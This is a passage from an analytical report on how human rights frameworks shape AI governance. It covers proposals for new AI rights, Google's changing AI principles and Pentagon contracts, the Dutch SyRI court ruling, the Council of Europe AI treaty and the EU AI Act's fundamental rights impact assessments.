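Shany would fill the gaps in existing law with new rights. In a November 2025 white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which Tasioulas directs, he proposes an international AI bill of human rights. It would cover access to AI, privacy, algorithmic bias, transparency, manipulation, human decisions and contact, and accountability for harm. Some of this would extend existing rights. For example, courts must give reasons for their judgments, but no general human right entitles a borrower to an explanation of a private lender's software.

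A right to a human decision would be newer, and Tasioulas has made a moral case for it, using AI judges as his example. He takes seriously the arguments for such judges, including India's backlog of 30 million court cases and the inconsistency of judges in the United States, where one admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another 88%. But he thinks defendants should get reasons they can understand, from someone who can answer for the decision and who shares the human condition. Depending on the decision, the right might mean being able to opt out of automation, being able to appeal to a human, or a ban on using the machine at all.

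Medicine would test the limits of such a right. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer, and that it may hardly matter whether a doctor or a machine makes the diagnosis. Shany would keep humans closely involved in life-and-death decisions in health care even if the patient agreed to let a machine decide. The two views are compatible if diagnosis and treatment are separate decisions, but in practice the diagnosis often settles the treatment. Whoever drafted the right would need a moral argument about which medical decisions it should cover.

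New rights would still have to be weighed, since Shany treats all seven as open to limits, several of them under the same test of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. They would also not be binding at first. The experts he consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, so he recommends starting with a non-binding text, as the UN did with the UDHR. The binding covenants followed eighteen years later. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) urges action now because protections may be too expensive or impossible to add later. By that reasoning, another eighteen years would be far too long to wait.

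### Where the two sides differ

Few people on either side hold the view the other side attacks. Canca would use the UDHR to find out what might be wrong with a system, and Jones does not think human rights are all of ethics. The two sides do disagree about what should come first. Raso, Hilligoss and Krishnamurthy would give human rights "pride of place". Tasioulas rejects any single master concept, including human rights, and would consider solidarity or the environment from the start. The disagreement would matter little for the cancer system, since the main values at stake there are already rights. It would matter much more for a system that left everyone's rights intact but made society far less equal.

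The other real disagreement is over who should decide when values conflict. Canca relies on moral reasoning, and accepts that it may leave several defensible answers. Human rights lawyers would rather have a court give one answer that binds the parties, even if a philosopher could improve on it. Shany is also a lawyer, but wants representative bodies to help write the new rights. The preference for courts makes most sense where a court can enforce its decision. Many people harmed by foreign AI companies have no such court. In those cases, lawyers and ethicists both have to rely on persuasion, and the lawyers' main advantage is that most governments have already accepted their premises.

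## Whether citing human rights changes what companies and governments do

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues did not track what the organisations in their sample did after publishing their principles. The evidence since 2020 is scattered across further counts of documents, Google's record, a Dutch court case, a treaty and the EU's AI Act.

### Mentions and commitments

In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) reviewed 116 documents for a Council of Europe committee that was considering a treaty on AI. They found that 62 of the documents (53%) explicitly supported human rights.

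This figure is lower than the white paper's 64%, but Ienca and Vayena counted only documents that made recommendations about human rights, whereas Fjeld's team counted any mention. Ienca and Vayena also left out intergovernmental bodies, which nearly always cite human rights. Because they used the white paper as one of four starting lists, the samples overlap and their result is not an independent check. Neither percentage measures how deeply the documents engage with human rights.

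Ienca and Vayena found that organisations in Council of Europe states addressed human rights more often (58%) than those elsewhere (50%). Outside the member states, the rate was 37% (14 of roughly 38) for documents from the Council's observer states, most of them American, and 68% (17 of 25) for documents from neither members nor observers. Europe was therefore ahead of the United States but behind this last group, although about half of the group's documents probably came from international organisations with no home country.

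In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) looked more closely at how thoroughly AI strategies address human rights. They worked at Global Partners Digital, which promotes human rights in digital policy, and at Stanford University. They read the strategies of more than 30 states and two regional groups, and interviewed seven experts. Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually only in passing. A few, including those of Denmark and the Netherlands, made human rights central to their approach.

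The second edition does not give the exact number of strategies behind "most", so nobody can compare its result with the white paper's 46% for government documents. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2020) reached the same conclusion in the first edition, from strategies adopted before January 2020. The second edition covers those strategies again, so the two editions should be counted as one finding.

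Their list of which rights the strategies discuss is more informative. Fifteen strategies discuss privacy and 14 discuss equality, but only four discuss the right to an effective remedy. If Jones is right that ethics is weakest on remedy, most governments took from human rights law the parts that ethics codes already covered. The strategies also tended to be specific about research funding and training but vague about how anyone would protect rights.

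Whether a government's AI strategy mentions human rights is a poor guide to the government's conduct. Russia's strategy requires those who carry it out to protect human rights, yet the campaign group Freedom House gave the country 20 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Some European governments did not mention human rights at all, perhaps because they took them for granted, as several interviewees suggested. Bradley and colleagues suspect that a few governments use human rights language mainly to make their plans look legitimate.

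### Google's list of excluded uses

Companies' promises are easier to test when they are specific, because outsiders can compare them with the contracts the companies sign. Google's 2018 principles, one of the eight private-sector documents in the white paper, were unusually specific. Google listed seven objectives and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy, and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

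Google wrote its AI principles after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC. Thousands of employees had objected to helping the military analyse drone footage. About a week before it published the principles, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, so the protest explains that decision better than the principles do.

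Better evidence of an effect came four months later, in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications might have been enough by themselves, but the company did at least treat its principles as a reason to give up potential revenue.

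Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Google's *AI Principles* now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| Subject | Google's principles in 2018 | Google's principles since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No specific commitment |
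| Surveillance | No technology that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific commitment |
| Human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with those principles, and with user goals and social responsibility |
| Risk of harm | Where the risk is material, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

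The phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" appears in both versions of Google's AI principles. In 2018 it was part of a prohibition, and now it is one of several things that Google's internal procedures should take into account. Under the white paper's coding rules, both versions would count as referring to human rights and neither as using them as a framework, so a researcher who repeated the count in 2025 would have recorded no change at Google.

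Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited human rights in support of the revision, although it removed a human rights prohibition. In Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day, they argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They also said that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

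The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called the remaining reference "almost meaningless". That goes slightly too far, since the UN Guiding Principles expect companies to carry out due diligence. Alexandria Walden of Google told a panel in June 2025 that Google's AI principles build on its commitment to the Guiding Principles and that its board reviews human rights risks, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). But due diligence happens largely inside the company, so outsiders cannot check it as easily as they could check a contract against the old list.

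In 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on interviews by the BBC, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto particular uses and seemed to know little about them. If so, it is hard to see how the company could carry out the due diligence in its own principles. Google replied that it reviews such contracts consistently and that the review includes compliance with its AI principles.

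If Google had kept the list, this contract would have been more awkward to defend, but perhaps still possible. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and four other companies signed similar agreements, so demand from the Pentagon and competition between suppliers may be enough to explain Google's decision. Google could also have argued that the old list allowed the contract. The human rights item concerned a technology's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The weapons item was similarly limited, and in 2018 Google had expressly left room for other military work.

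Principles can still matter to the people who work under them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in the same month as Kirsch. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military contracts rather than speculative fears about future AI. She told the BBC that she had lost confidence in the company's loyalty to the moral values it professed. Google's principles gave her a standard to judge the company by but no way to enforce it. When Google dropped its list in 2025, Amnesty International called on the company to reverse the change and on states to pass binding rules, because it considered self-regulation a facade.

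### The Dutch judgment on SyRI

In October 2019, the Dutch government published one of the few national strategies that discussed human rights in depth. That same month, its lawyers were in court in The Hague defending a system that the judges later found incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, helped public bodies look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. These bodies could combine up to 17 categories of data about people, including their work, housing, education, debts and benefits. Software then compared this data with a risk model and flagged people who might merit investigation. Public bodies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers sued the state. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, wrote to the court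 supporting their case.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled for the coalition under Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. It then applied a form of the proportionality test, asking whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives.

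The court found that it did not, mainly because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators and did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. They therefore could not check how the software had reached its result or effectively challenge it. The court also could not check whether the system was discriminating against people with low incomes or a migrant background, which it considered a real risk given where the authorities had used SyRI. It held that the legislation behind the system had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and ended SyRI.

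This is the clearest case in which human rights law stopped an algorithmic system. The outcome owed little to AI principles, because the coalition relied on a treaty that already bound the state and on a court with power to apply it. The coalition could have brought the same case if the government had never mentioned human rights in its AI strategy. The Dutch constitution gives courts unusually strong power to apply treaties. Judges cannot test acts of parliament against the constitution itself, but they must refuse to apply legislation that conflicts with binding treaty provisions on individual rights.

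The judgment was also narrow. The court objected to the secrecy and weak safeguards in one piece of legislation, and left parliament free to try again. Parliament later passed another law that lets groups of public bodies share and analyse personal data. Opponents nicknamed it "Super SyRI", and it began to take effect in 2025. The ruling also did not help the tens of thousands of parents whom the tax authority had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, in some cases after separate software had selected them for checks. The government resigned over that scandal in January 2021.

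### A treaty on AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, but signing alone does not bind a state to its terms.

The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to Eunews. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The database already included Albania's signature but still gave no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty was not yet in force in mid-June 2026.

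The EU's ratification covers a large market but counts only once, and it doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states have left the signing to the EU. If they also leave ratification to it, the three will have to come from the Council's 19 other members, such as Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine.

Once in force, the treaty will cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. A government that prefers guidance and voluntary codes can argue that these are appropriate measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to contracts like Google's with the Pentagon even if the United States ratified it.

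Enforcement under this treaty is weaker than in the SyRI case. Parties must provide remedies in their own legal systems and report to a conference of the parties, but individuals cannot bring complaints under the treaty to an international court. The European Convention on Human Rights will probably remain more useful for Europeans who want to challenge their own governments.

### From the expert group to the AI Act

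The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that a principles document influenced the law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, one of the white paper's five framework documents. Although the title refers to ethics, the experts began with the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and international law. They derived four ethical principles from these rights, and then seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency.

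Some governments took up the guidelines directly. According to Bradley and colleagues, Lithuania's strategy treats them as the foundation for ethical principles across the EU. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Legislators made oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency compulsory for these systems, but left environmental protection mostly to voluntary codes. They also mention the guidelines and all seven requirements in the preamble to the final Act.

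The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 has a less direct history. The expert group had recommended carrying out such an assessment before developing any system that might harm fundamental rights, including an evaluation of whether the risks could be reduced, or justified as necessary in a democratic society. The Commission did not include this in its proposal. More than a hundred civil society organisations, including Access Now, then campaigned for a compulsory assessment, and the European Parliament added one in June 2023. Parliament's version would have required organisations to refrain from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate the risks.

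The final version is weaker. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set the price of life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, they have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it may affect, and what harm it may do them
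- how humans will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

They must send the results to a regulator, and public authorities generally have to put a summary in an EU database. A Dutch agency planning a new SyRI would probably have to go through this process, and would find it harder to keep the system secret. But Article 27 does not require the agency to assess whether the intrusion is necessary or proportionate, the test SyRI failed. It also does not expressly forbid the agency to go ahead after a bad result. The Act's fines for breaching other duties do not cover this one, so penalties depend on national law.

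It is debatable whether heavier penalties would help. On the panel with Walden, according to Digital Watch's summary, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India suggested that companies may look for problems more honestly if finding one doesn't automatically have bad consequences. This is plausible for companies that want to know about their problems, but others could easily treat an assessment without consequences as just a form to fill in.

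The effect of the fundamental rights impact assessments required by Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is hard to judge, because organisations have had little practice with them. The Act came into force in August 2024, but Article 27 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the high-risk uses that Article 27 covers, to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, organisations would have had only four months' experience of the assessments by December 2026. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

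The guidelines may instead owe their influence to the position of the people who wrote them. The Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had appointed the expert group. The Toronto Declaration is based at least as firmly on human rights law and demands stronger remedies, but the people who wrote it had no such way to get it into legislation. The Charter also binds the EU's institutions, so legislators would have had to consider fundamental rights in any law on AI, whatever the experts had written. The difference the guidelines made was probably in the details, such as what a developer should do about data governance or human oversight.
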